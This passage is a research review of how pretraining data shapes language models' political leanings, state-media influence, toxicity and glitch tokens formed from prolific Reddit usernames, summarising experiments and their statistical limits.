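The four pretraining corpora also have nearly the same political positions, with an average correlation of 0.96, so there is no way to tell whether a model follows its own corpus or would have followed any of them. Shared documents alone can't explain the similarity, because the researchers deliberately chose models whose corpora barely overlap.

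The size of this problem can be calculated. If a model correlates with one corpus at a, and that corpus correlates with another at b, then the model's correlation with the second corpus must be at least

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The Olmo 3 base model correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.92, and Dolma 3 correlates with The Pile at 0.953. Olmo 3 must therefore correlate with The Pile at 0.76 or more, although Ai2 didn't train it on The Pile. Pythia, which was trained on The Pile, correlates with it at only 0.66.

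The base models' answers add noise to the comparison. Olmo 3 and Falcon 2 had no statistically significant position on two of the eight issues, and Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, had none on four. Pythia also leaned slightly toward limits on immigration, although more documents in The Pile opposed such limits (533) than supported them (459).

A model's positions could correlate perfectly with the amount of text on each side without matching it. Suppose that 45, 50 and 55 percent of the text supports three policies, and a model supports them 5, 50 and 95 percent of the time. The correlation is 1, but the model greatly exaggerates the small majorities in the text. Neither study tests whether the percentages themselves match, as the training objective implies they will.

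The two studies make it plausible that models pick up the general political leaning of their training text. They can't show that changing the balance of the text would change a model's positions, because neither study varied that balance.

### Training models on partisan text

Experiments can settle that question by continuing to train a model on chosen text. Feng, Park and colleagues did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), using partisan news and Reddit posts. In a discussion of tuning, Xu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that further training shifts a model's opinions relatively little. But the study continued next-token training on partisan text, which differs from training on instructions or human ratings. It also sorted text by outlet or subreddit, so it tested the influence of communities rather than individual authors.

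*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) gives the most complete account of how text from a single source, the Chinese state, enters and affects language models. In six linked studies, the researchers looked for the state's writing in a training corpus, tested whether commercial models had memorized it, trained a model on it, and compared models' answers in different languages.

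### Finding the state's text in a corpus

Waight and colleagues began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 articles, from both Communist Party and commercial newspapers, that an earlier study had traced to scripts from the central government. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

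They compared these articles with the roughly 189 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl. Two documents matched if their similarity, based on shared five-word sequences, was at least 0.2. Two texts with 500 different sequences each would reach this cutoff if they shared roughly 100. Two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86 percent of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

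About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the corpus, matched. The rate was close to this average for pages that mentioned soccer or the weather, but ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent for pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions. By the same method, 0.13 percent of the corpus matched Chinese Wikipedia, about one-twelfth of the overall rate.

The state's text, like Cicero's, is far more prominent on one subject than in the collection as a whole. But the 24 percent is a share of documents, and most of the matching documents were not full reprints. Many combined material from several places, and only some of their text overlapped with the state's.

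Only 12.2 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, compared with 7.64 percent of all the Chinese documents. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. The 12.2 percent is probably too low, because the researchers' list of government and news sites was incomplete. Still, a developer who blocked every site on that list would have kept about 88 percent of the matching documents.

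The developers of CulturaX had already removed duplicates, but the state's passages remained, presumably because the rest of each page was different. Waight and colleagues think that direct reprinting explains only some of the matches. More often, official phrases probably spread across the Chinese internet as other people adopted them.

Counting authors or websites would miss this concentration. A script from the central government appears in many newspapers under many names, so text that seems to come from hundreds of writers may have one source. Similarly, counting only a prolific poster's own posts could understate the poster's influence if other users repeat the same phrases.

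### Testing commercial models for memorized phrases

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorized text from state-coordinated media. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially characteristic of that media and a similar number from the rest of CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted the phrase as memorized if less than 40 percent of the characters had to change to turn the continuation into the real ending.

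The five models, all versions of GPT or Claude, completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state's phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from elsewhere on the Chinese web. The state's phrases were also less predictable by a standard measure, so easily guessed endings alone don't explain the result.

This is good evidence that the models' training data included the phrases, but not of how much state media it contained. The researchers chose phrases that recur in many documents, since models memorize repeated text best. Some were official slogans that a model could have learned from many different pages. To check whether the training data included the articles themselves, the researchers also tested three-sentence passages from widely printed scripts, and the models could reproduce some of them.

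### Training Llama on three kinds of Chinese text

Showing that the text was in the training data doesn't show that it changed the models' answers. For that, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained three copies on 64,000 documents each:

- newspaper articles scripted by the government
- other articles from the state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
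- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, with anything resembling state-coordinated media removed

The researchers then tuned each copy on the same set of English instructions and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a version of Llama that had the same tuning but no extra pretraining, and picked the answer more favorable to China. If the extra pretraining had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked that copy's answer about half the time.

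Training on scripted news, unscripted news or ordinary web pages made the model's answers about China more favorable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the trained copy gave the more favorable answer almost 80 percent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages said yes, the copy trained on unscripted news called China's system a hybrid, and the copy trained on scripted news called the country a democracy.

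The most informative comparison in the experiment is between scripted and unscripted news. Both sets had the same number of articles on broadly similar topics, and both came from state-controlled press, yet the scripted articles moved the model further. Volume alone can't explain that difference, so the content of the text mattered too, and perhaps also how consistently it used the same phrases.

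The 80 percent figure measures how often the answers were more favorable, not by how much. If every answer became only slightly more favorable, the figure would be 100 percent. The experiment also included no mixtures of favorable and critical text. A direct test of whether positions follow the amount of text would train copies of a model on several mixtures, such as 50, 60 and 80 percent favorable, and check whether the answers became correspondingly more favorable.

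The amount of text needed was small. The model processed at most 512 tokens at a time, so 6,400 articles amount to no more than 3.3 million tokens. One very prolific writer could produce that much, since Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction is longer.

But the conditions greatly favored the new text. Llama had been trained on little other Chinese text, and the scripted articles came at the end of training, when text tends to have more influence. A prolific poster's writing in English would be mixed with trillions of other tokens. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as showing a plausible mechanism and don't claim to know how closely it resembles the training of commercial models.

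Later checks mostly supported the result. The researchers found a similar pattern with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. The effect shrank when they translated the tuning instructions into Chinese, so tuning can partly counteract what a model learns from such text. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles. Answers in English changed less.

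### Asking the same question in two languages

The researchers couldn't retrain commercial models, but they could use the language pattern to test them. If state media influenced these models mainly through Chinese text, the models should answer questions about China more favorably in Chinese than in English.

They put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair was in the same language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which answer had come from which prompt, chose the more favorable one. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time. On questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

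When language models judged the answers, the answer to the Chinese prompt won between 68.8 percent (Claude Sonnet) and 88.2 percent (Claude Opus) of comparisons. The effect was stronger in each company's larger model. The pattern also held for 822 questions that people had asked ChatGPT and for 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

Even without state influence on the media, people writing in Chinese might be more favorable to China than people writing in English. Waight and colleagues therefore compared 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its official language. They asked four models about each country in its own language and in English, then compared the results with a ranking of press freedom.

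For countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language were more favorable to the government than answers in English. For the freest countries, the local-language answers were about equally favorable or slightly more critical. Ordinary patriotism alone should have made the local-language answers more favorable for free countries too. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in these languages instead, so it doesn't come from a general tendency to be more positive in some languages.

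The 37-country comparison is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from those with a free press in many other ways. The case for state influence is strongest when all six studies are considered together, because an alternative explanation for one usually can't explain the others. The researchers ran the main audits between November 2023 and February 2025, and later replicated the memorization test and both language comparisons on the newest models available at publication.

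### How a government differs from many prolific posters

A government and a prolific poster can both supply far more text than an ordinary person. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence on a model when it produces a large amount of one kind of content and phrases its main ideas consistently. They also expect its influence to be greater in a language that is rare in the training data and little used outside the institution's country. Prolific English-speaking posters, as a group, produce a large amount of one kind of content, but they don't follow a shared script, and they write in the most common language in most corpora.

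They also disagree with one another, which makes their influence cancel out. Suppose that half of all posters support a policy and that their opinions have nothing to do with how much they write. Any skew then comes from chance. If k prolific posters and m other posters write the text, its typical size is

(s − h) × √(0.25/k + 0.25/m)

where s and h are again the prolific group's shares of the text and of the people. In the forum where 10 of 100 posters write 80 percent of the text, the typical skew is about 12 points in one direction or the other, because ten people can easily happen to agree. If 10,000 of 100,000 posters write 80 percent, it is less than half a point. A large group of independent posters can therefore cause a large skew only if their opinions differ systematically from everyone else's.

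Scripted articles don't cancel out in this way. If a thousand newspapers print the same script, k is still 1 for that script. Waight and colleagues measured the influence of a source whose output was already coordinated, so their results can't serve as an estimate of prolific-poster skew.

A government can also remove text. Suppose that 24 of every 100 documents about a leader contain scripted praise and the other 76 are evenly divided between praise and criticism, so that 62 praise the leader and 38 criticize him. If censors then delete half of the criticism, praise makes up 62 of the remaining 81 documents, or 77 percent. The 37-country comparison can't separate the effect of adding text from the effect of removing it, because governments that fill the press with their own message usually suppress other messages too. Most prolific posters can only add text, although those who moderate a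 forum can delete other people's posts.

The difference is smaller when posters coordinate or when few other people write in their language. A campaign whose members repeat the same talking points would affect a model more like a state newspaper than like a crowd. In a language with little text online, a handful of prolific writers could supply much of what a model learns about local politics. In a smaller study of public health information, covering 41 vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that institutions other than state media can also influence models, and that this is easier when few others write in their language.

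## Where does the toxicity of pretrained models come from?

Toxicity is easier to trace to training text than political opinion is, because one classifier can score both the text and the model's output, and several teams have trained models on more or less toxic text. Their experiments are good evidence about how much of a model's toxicity comes from its training text, but much weaker evidence about prolific posters, because the researchers sorted text by document, website or forum and never by author.

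### Toxic text with and without a prompt

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built a toxicity test that is still used, and ran it on OpenAI's first three GPT models and on CTRL. GPT-1 was trained on books, GPT-2 on web pages linked on Reddit, and GPT-3 on a mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Each of CTRL's training documents began with a label for its source, and the researchers ran the model twice, once with the label for web pages and once with the label for Wikipedia.

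RealToxicityPrompts first sampled 10,000 passages of up to 20 tokens from each model without a prompt. It scored them with the Perspective classifier and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. For every model, the highest score among 100 random passages was on average above this threshold, and for GPT-2 it averaged 0.65. GPT-1 needed the fewest passages to reach high scores, and CTRL with the Wikipedia label scored well below the others.

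The researchers drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and split each sentence in half. The first halves became about 99,000 prompts, about 22,000 of which were themselves toxic. Each model continued every prompt 25 times, and the table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic.

| Model | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
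|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL, web label | 85% | 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia label | 82% | 44% |

Counting "at least one in 25" makes a rare event look common. If each continuation has a probability p of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is

1 − (1 − p)²⁵

Without a prompt, GPT-2's figure was 33 percent, which corresponds to a p of only 1.6 percent. After non-toxic prompts, its figure was 48 percent, which corresponds to a p of 2.6 percent if every prompt is equally risky, and to a higher average p if some prompts are much riskier than others. If toxic prompts are also equally risky, p after them is about 8 percent.

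CTRL was trained on many sources, including OpenWebText, and its Wikipedia label only indicates which source to imitate. Gehman and colleagues wrote that the version with this label had trained on just Wikipedia, and were surprised that it was still so toxic, though their own appendix lists the other sources. Their result shows that a prompt can outweigh a label, not that training on Wikipedia makes a model toxic. Bayes' rule would roughly predict this, because half a sentence from an angry web page is strong evidence that the text is not from an encyclopedia.

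For 1,225 prompts, all five models produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity. Many of these prompts were already toxic, while others were innocuous but contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

### What a toxicity score measures

Perspective was trained on human ratings of comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. When Gehman and colleagues checked it by hand, their judgments agreed with its toxicity scores on 88 percent of 100 OpenWebText documents and 80 percent of 100 passages generated by GPT-2.

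Perspective API's mistakes affect some writers more than others. In the prompts, toxicity scores rose with the likelihood that the text was in African American English (r = 0.16). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the classifier and found many similar problems. In its developers' early tests, the classifier rated the harmless sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

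Such errors could create a false difference between heavy and light posters. If the heaviest posters on a site often wrote in African American English, or about being gay, they would seem more toxic than other posters even if they were just as polite.

Researchers also disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues interpreted it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that the developers had adjusted the scores to a collection in which half of the texts were toxic, unlike any real corpus. In such a collection, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. In a corpus where only 2 percent of the texts are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 9 × 0.02/0.98, or a probability of about 16 percent. A count of "toxic" documents in that corpus may therefore include many harmless ones.

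Google also retrained the classifier without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, and the number of toxic prompts fell by 49 percent. Comparisons within a study that used one version throughout are still useful, but comparisons between studies from different years are much less reliable.

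### The toxic pages in GPT-2's corpus

Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3 percent of the documents in WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, were toxic, compared with 2.1 percent in OpenWebText. Each corpus has about 8 million documents. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective, the classifier used to measure toxicity, scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so these percentages may describe the openings of the documents more than the rest.

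OpenAI excluded a list of offensive subreddits when it built WebText, yet WebText was twice as toxic as OpenWebText, an imitation of it. The two corpora cover different periods, which may explain some of the gap. But if a few notorious forums supplied most of the toxicity, the blocklist should have reduced it more.

The sources of OpenWebText can be checked more directly, because each document comes with its web address. The researchers looked up where on Reddit people had shared these addresses. At least 212,000 documents, or about 3 percent, came from links on subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined (a quarantine restricts access to a forum without closing it). These documents were considerably more toxic than the rest.

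At least 3 percent of OpenWebText's documents were shared in banned or quarantined subreddits. If one in ten of these documents were toxic, almost five times the average for the corpus, they would supply 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.3 percentage points of OpenWebText's 2.1, or one-seventh of its toxic documents. To supply half, 35 percent of them would have to be toxic. Their true contribution could be larger, because the records of who shared what are incomplete. But some of these pages may also have done well in ordinary subreddits, and those would have entered the corpus anyway.

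GPT-2's training data, WebText, included at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald, a quarantined forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 shared on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned. Gehman and colleagues could trace only the 2.3 million documents that appear in both WebText and OpenWebText. About 1.7 percent of these had been shared on r/The_Donald.

These are all linked pages rather than posts, and most of the largest sources were news sites. So even the toxic seventh in the calculation came from the people who wrote the pages, not the people who shared them.

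GPT-1 is stronger evidence against the idea that toxicity comes from online posters. It was trained on BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 self-published books that contains no forum threads and wasn't gathered through Reddit links. Yet GPT-1 was more toxic than GPT-2, with or without a prompt. When Gehman and colleagues scored 100,000 random sentences from the books, 9.1 percent were toxic.

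At most a few thousand people wrote this corpus, so in one sense its authorship is concentrated. But the toxic sentences the researchers quote come from fiction, and in one of them a character shouts insults at another. A polite novelist who writes a convincing bully gives a model much the same training examples as a real bully would. So even if most of a model's toxicity came from a few authors, those authors would not need to be hostile people.

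### Training on more or less toxic text

Gehman and colleagues also tested whether changing the training text changes a model's toxicity. They ranked OpenWebText's documents by toxicity and continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents from either the most toxic 2 percent or the least toxic 2 percent. When the original GPT-2 generated 25 passages without a prompt, the chance that at least one was toxic was 33 percent. This rose to 93 percent after training on the toxic documents and fell to 9 percent after training on the non-toxic ones. Blocking a list of offensive words as the original GPT-2 generated text lowered the chance only to 27 percent.

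Each set of documents was less than 2 percent of the size of the original corpus. But as with the scripted Chinese news, the model was trained on this text last, with no other text mixed in.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) instead filtered the corpus before pretraining. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. C4's developers had already removed every page containing a word on a list of offensive terms, and only 0.6 percent of the remaining documents were toxic. Welbl and colleagues then made three smaller versions of C4 by removing documents with toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, and trained a new model on each.

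The last column of the table uses the formula for 25 passages to estimate how many individual passages were toxic when the models had no prompt.

| Training text | Toxic documents | At least one toxic passage in 25 | Toxic passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, scores up to 0.05 | 0% | 4% | 0.2% |
| C4, scores up to 0.2 | 0% | 9% | 0.4% |
| C4 | 0.6% | 16% | 0.7% |
| WebText (GPT-2) | 4.3% | 33% | 1.6% |
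| WebText, then toxic documents | nearly all of the added text | 93% | 10% |

In every row, models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output, but not proportionally more. WebText had seven times C4's rate of toxic documents, but GPT-2's output was only a little over twice as toxic as that of the model trained on C4. This comparison is rough because the models also differed in size and design. Even after further training on documents that were nearly all toxic, about 90 percent of the passages GPT-2 generated were still not toxic. One likely reason is that most 20-token stretches of a toxic document are harmless on their own.

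The difference between models trained on these two corpora mostly disappeared when they were given a prompt. After toxic prompts, the C4 model produced at least one toxic continuation 87 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for GPT-2. After non-toxic prompts, the figures were 44 and 48 percent. Only stricter filtering, at a threshold of 0.05, reduced the rates substantially, to 41 percent after toxic prompts and 17 percent after non-toxic ones.

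A small surplus of toxic text from prolific posters would therefore probably show up more clearly without a prompt.

### What toxicity filters remove

Strict filters discard far more than toxic text. Fewer than one in a hundred documents in C4 were toxic, but the 0.05 threshold removed 78 percent of all documents. The model trained on the remaining documents predicted text about as well as a model less than a third of its size trained on all of C4.

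Welbl and colleagues found that filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The loss was larger for tweets in African American English than for tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. The unfiltered model was already worse at African American English, which appeared in only 0.07 percent of C4's documents. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about the women. Among the ethnic groups in the test, filtering worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans.

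Filtering also made high Perspective scores less reliable. Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic overall, but after the strongest measures, they judged most passages scoring above 0.75 harmless. Of the passages from the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay".

Newer filters have similar faults. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters on sentences from Common Crawl that at least one of them had flagged. C4's word list flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 99.3 percent of the sentences about Central Americans, while the classifier used for Dolma flagged 8.1 percent.

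Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the ones the filters had flagged. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences that the automated systems disagreed on, so the filters' usual error rate may be lower. Still, a filter that responds to a text's subject as much as its tone will change whose writing a model learns from. It could remove a polite person's 5,000 posts about gender and keep another person's 5,000 insulting posts about football, if the football posts avoid the listed words.

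Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the trade-off with 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters. Filtering out documents with toxicity scores above 0.3 removed 39 percent of their copy of C4 and lowered toxic output by 52 percent, but made the model about 5 percent worse at recognizing toxic text. When they instead removed the 8 percent of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, toxic output rose by 16 percent.

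Longpre and colleagues found that about 24 percent of the text in their copy of C4 scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective, while Welbl and colleagues had found only 0.6 percent of documents at that level. The word list probably explains much of the gap. Longpre and colleagues seem to have started from a version that hadn't been filtered with it, since applying the list removed 21 percent of their text. Changes to Perspective may also have contributed. A figure such as 0.6 percent therefore applies to one version of the corpus and one version of the classifier.

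Filtering training data for quality can make a model more toxic. Longpre and colleagues tried a classifier that keeps web pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected sites. This filtering improved the models' answers to questions, but it also raised toxic output by 7 to 11 percent. The researchers could not fully explain the increase, though part of the reason may be that books score high on both quality and toxicity.

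### Removing one source at a time

The most direct evidence about the sources of toxicity comes from another experiment in the same study. Longpre and colleagues divided the Pile, an open corpus, into nine kinds of text and trained nine models, each with one kind left out. The table shows the average percentage change in toxic output on three tests.

| Text removed | Share of the training data | Change in toxic output |
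|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −5.2% |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1% |
| Academic papers | 12.9% | −1.2% |
| Chat logs, Hacker News, emails and subtitles | 1.2% | +0.4% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% |

Removing biomedical papers, legal text or code changed toxic output by less than 1 percent. Removing Wikipedia caused the clearest increase, presumably because its calm prose had been diluting the toxic text in the rest of the training data.

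Books and Reddit-linked pages made the most difference for their size, which fits what Gehman and colleagues found about GPT-1 and GPT-2. Removing the group that includes Hacker News, a technology forum, had almost no effect. That group is the closest in the table to text by posters, but it also contains film subtitles, European Parliament debates and emails from the energy company Enron. At 1.2 percent of the data, it was also probably too small to have a measurable effect.

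The researchers trained each model only once, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. Even the larger changes were modest, and no single source was responsible for most of the toxicity. Removing either books or Reddit's links from the training data left a model about 95 percent as toxic as before.

OPT, Meta's 175-billion-parameter model from 2022, was trained on far more text by online posters, including a large archive of Reddit comments. It responded to prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM did. Its developers suspected that unmoderated social media text was the cause. This is plausible, but the three models differed in many other ways, and even if the Reddit archive was the cause, that would not show that its heaviest posters were responsible.

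### Adding 4chan posts to a clean corpus

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that OPT's developers did not. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its extreme content. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent in 5-point steps. They trained each version twice from different random starting points.

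This is the best test of what posts do to a base model, because the corpus included the posts themselves and the researchers controlled the amount. Toxic output rose as the share of 4chan text in the corpus increased from 0 to 20 percent. With 10 percent 4chan text, the toxicity of continuations on a sample of 3,000 RealToxicityPrompts rose from 31 to 46 on a scale of 0 to 100. On a second set of prompts, about 13 minority groups, it rose from 41 to 50.

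The first increase is larger than 4chan's share of the text can explain by itself. Suppose that the scores are averages over continuations, that the model imitated 4chan 10 percent of the time, and that it otherwise behaved like the clean model. Even if every 4chan-style continuation scored 100, the average would be only

0.9 × 31 + 0.1 × 100 ≈ 38

To reach 46, the model would have to imitate 4chan at least 22 percent of the time. This is probably because the prompts, more than a fifth of which are toxic, resemble 4chan more than they resemble C4. A small group of hostile posters could therefore have an outsized effect on what a model writes in a hostile conversation, and a much smaller effect in other conversations.

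The experiment doesn't distinguish the effect of a few prolific posters from that of a crowd, because most people on 4chan post without a name and it is hard to tell how many people wrote the added text. None of the toxicity studies here varied how much of the text came from a few authors while keeping the content fixed.

Reddit posts have account names, so a study could use them to test whether a model's toxicity depends on how many people wrote its training data. One corpus might take its posts from 1,000 heavy users and another from 100,000 light users, with the same total length, topics and toxicity scores. The training loss is computed over tokens regardless of who wrote them, so models trained on the two corpora should be about equally toxic. If they were not, the cause would probably be something that comes with concentration, such as a few people's favorite insults being repeated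 often.

By that reasoning, prolific posters make a base model more toxic only if their text is more toxic than other people's, and the Reddit and Wikipedia data showed little sign of that. The 4chan result shows that toxic posts strongly affect a model, but it isn't evidence that the people who post most write a disproportionate share of them.

### After tuning

Training on the same 4chan posts made the model *less* toxic after the researchers tried to detoxify it. The table compares the clean version with the 10 percent version on RealToxicityPrompts. "Steering" means shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with less toxic text as it generates text.

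| Method | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Tuning on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Tuning on better and worse answers | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Li and colleagues think that a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress without affecting anything else. In support, they found that simple classifiers detected toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than from that of the clean model. But with steering, toxicity was lowest at around 10 percent 4chan text and rose beyond that. Strong steering also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, particularly the one that had seen 4chan.

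The experiment used a small model and at most 26 billion tokens, so the best percentage for a large model could be quite different. But the reversal means that a chatbot's politeness is poor evidence of how toxic its training data was, since a polite chatbot may have learned from more abusive text than a ruder one.

*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the tuned version of Mistral 7B produced fewer toxic outputs than the base version, and that its most toxic outputs had much lower toxicity scores. This is consistent with tuning having a large effect on toxicity. All the models in the study still gave toxic responses to toxic prompts, but their responses to non-toxic prompts were generally non-toxic.

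Much of the evidence on base models is old. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a replication that again used GPT-2, partly because it takes little compute to run and is already a standard for comparison. GPT-2's results may be a poor guide to a base model trained on a corpus like Dolma 3, which is much more heavily filtered and contains far more science and code. Such a model should be less toxic without a prompt, but the results from C4 suggest that a hostile prompt could still bring out much of the toxicity that remains.

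Google is closing Perspective on December 31, 2026, so measurements after that will also need a new classifier. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can at least compare a replacement with the original.

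## Can a single prolific author be detected in a trained model?

A few people posted so much on Reddit that their usernames became part of the vocabulary of OpenAI's early models. These usernames are a more direct trace of individual posters than the evidence about documents, websites or forums, but they show much less about the models than they seem to.

### Usernames as tokens

Before pretraining, developers build a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Most use byte-pair encoding, which splits a large sample of text into words and the words into bytes. In English, each byte is a single character. The method then counts every pair of neighboring pieces, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. It might join "t" and "h" into "th", and later "th" and "e" into "the". Common words end up as single tokens, and rare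 words stay in several pieces.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that this vocabulary contained odd tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "RandomRedditorWithNo". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A version of GPT-3 responded to other odd tokens with evasions, nonsense and insults.

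Several of these tokens were usernames from r/counting, a subreddit whose members count upward, one post at a time. They had nearly reached 5 million after almost a decade. *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023) quotes Watkins saying that six of the tokens belonged to people in the top ten of the forum's hall of fame. The leader, davidjl123, had 163,477 posts, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. His token is only "davidjl" because the tokenizer separates letters from digits before joining pieces.

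The tokenizer numbers its tokens in the order it creates them, so a string with a lower number was at least as common in the sample, when its token was created, as any string with a higher number was when its own token was created. The table compares the six names with ordinary tokens from the lists Rumbelow and Watkins published.

| Username token | Number | Created soon afterward | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
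| davidjl | 23,282 | runway | 23,443 |
| Smartstocks | 32,437 | Trotsky | 32,706 |
| RandomRedditorWithNo | 36,174 | Pharmaceutical | 37,175 |
| TheNitromeFan | 42,090 | Lucius | 42,477 |
| SolidGoldMagikarp | 43,453 | enegger (as in Schwarzenegger) | 44,028 |
| Adinida | 46,600 | phosphate | 46,926 |

"Kardashian" is number 48,099, so all six of these people were at least as prominent in the tokenizer's sample as the Kardashians.

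The usernames may have become tokens because Reddit prints one beside every post, but they may instead have come from the forum's leaderboard, the "Hall of Counters". *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces several of the names to the leaderboard, and a commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* found the code of a bot that apparently keeps the leaderboard up to date. If the sample contained many copies of the leaderboard, the names could have become tokens even if it contained none of the posts.

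Even one document can be enough to create a token. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, examined StarCoder2, a family of models whose developers published the tokenizer's data. They traced several long tokens to a single document that repeated a string of mock Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be. A list of Wordle solutions in another file produced tokens for Swiss German dialects. *Glitch Token Catalog* concludes that a few old comments on archive.org are probably why GPT-2's vocabulary has tokens for long runs of garbled accented letters. A username token therefore proves that the name occurred very often in the tokenizer's sample, but not that the sample included much of the person's writing.

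### Names that the model hardly saw

The tokenizer's sample and the model's training data are separate collections. If developers drop the r/counting pages after building the tokenizer, the names stay in the vocabulary but the model gets no examples of how people use them.

A model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training. An embedding that the model uses only for reading text changes very little unless its token appears in the training text. If the token never appears, the embedding stays near its random starting values or shrinks toward zero, and the model doesn't learn how to use it. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested this explanation for the odd behavior. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), adds that differences in starting values might explain why the same tokens have embeddings that are unusual in different ways in different models.

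*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports that a search of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, found no instances of the tokens for SolidGoldMagikarp or TheNitromeFan. This supports the explanation that developers excluded the sources of those two names from training, although the paper describes this as doubtful for most such tokens. It also reports that GPT-2 did not count when prompted with material from r/counting. However, ChatGPT once repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182", which might be a trace of the counting posts or an accident.

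Land and Bartolo developed a more systematic test. They flagged tokens whose embeddings were unusually small or similar to those of tokens known to be unused. They then prompted the model to repeat each flagged token, and confirmed it as under-trained if its probability never reached 1 percent. In OLMo, whose training data is public, the embedding measures correlated closely with how often each token appeared in that data, from the rarest to the most common.

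The results for usernames depended on the model. Fragments such as "TheNitrome" and "RandomRedditor" were under-trained in GPT-2, but "SolidGoldMagikarp" wasn't confirmed as under-trained there. It was confirmed in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer but have different training data. All of these models have the name in their vocabulary, so its presence there doesn't show whether a model learned anything about the person.

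For the few people who have their own token, its embedding could give a rough estimate of how often their name appeared in a model's training data, but not of how many of their words the data included.

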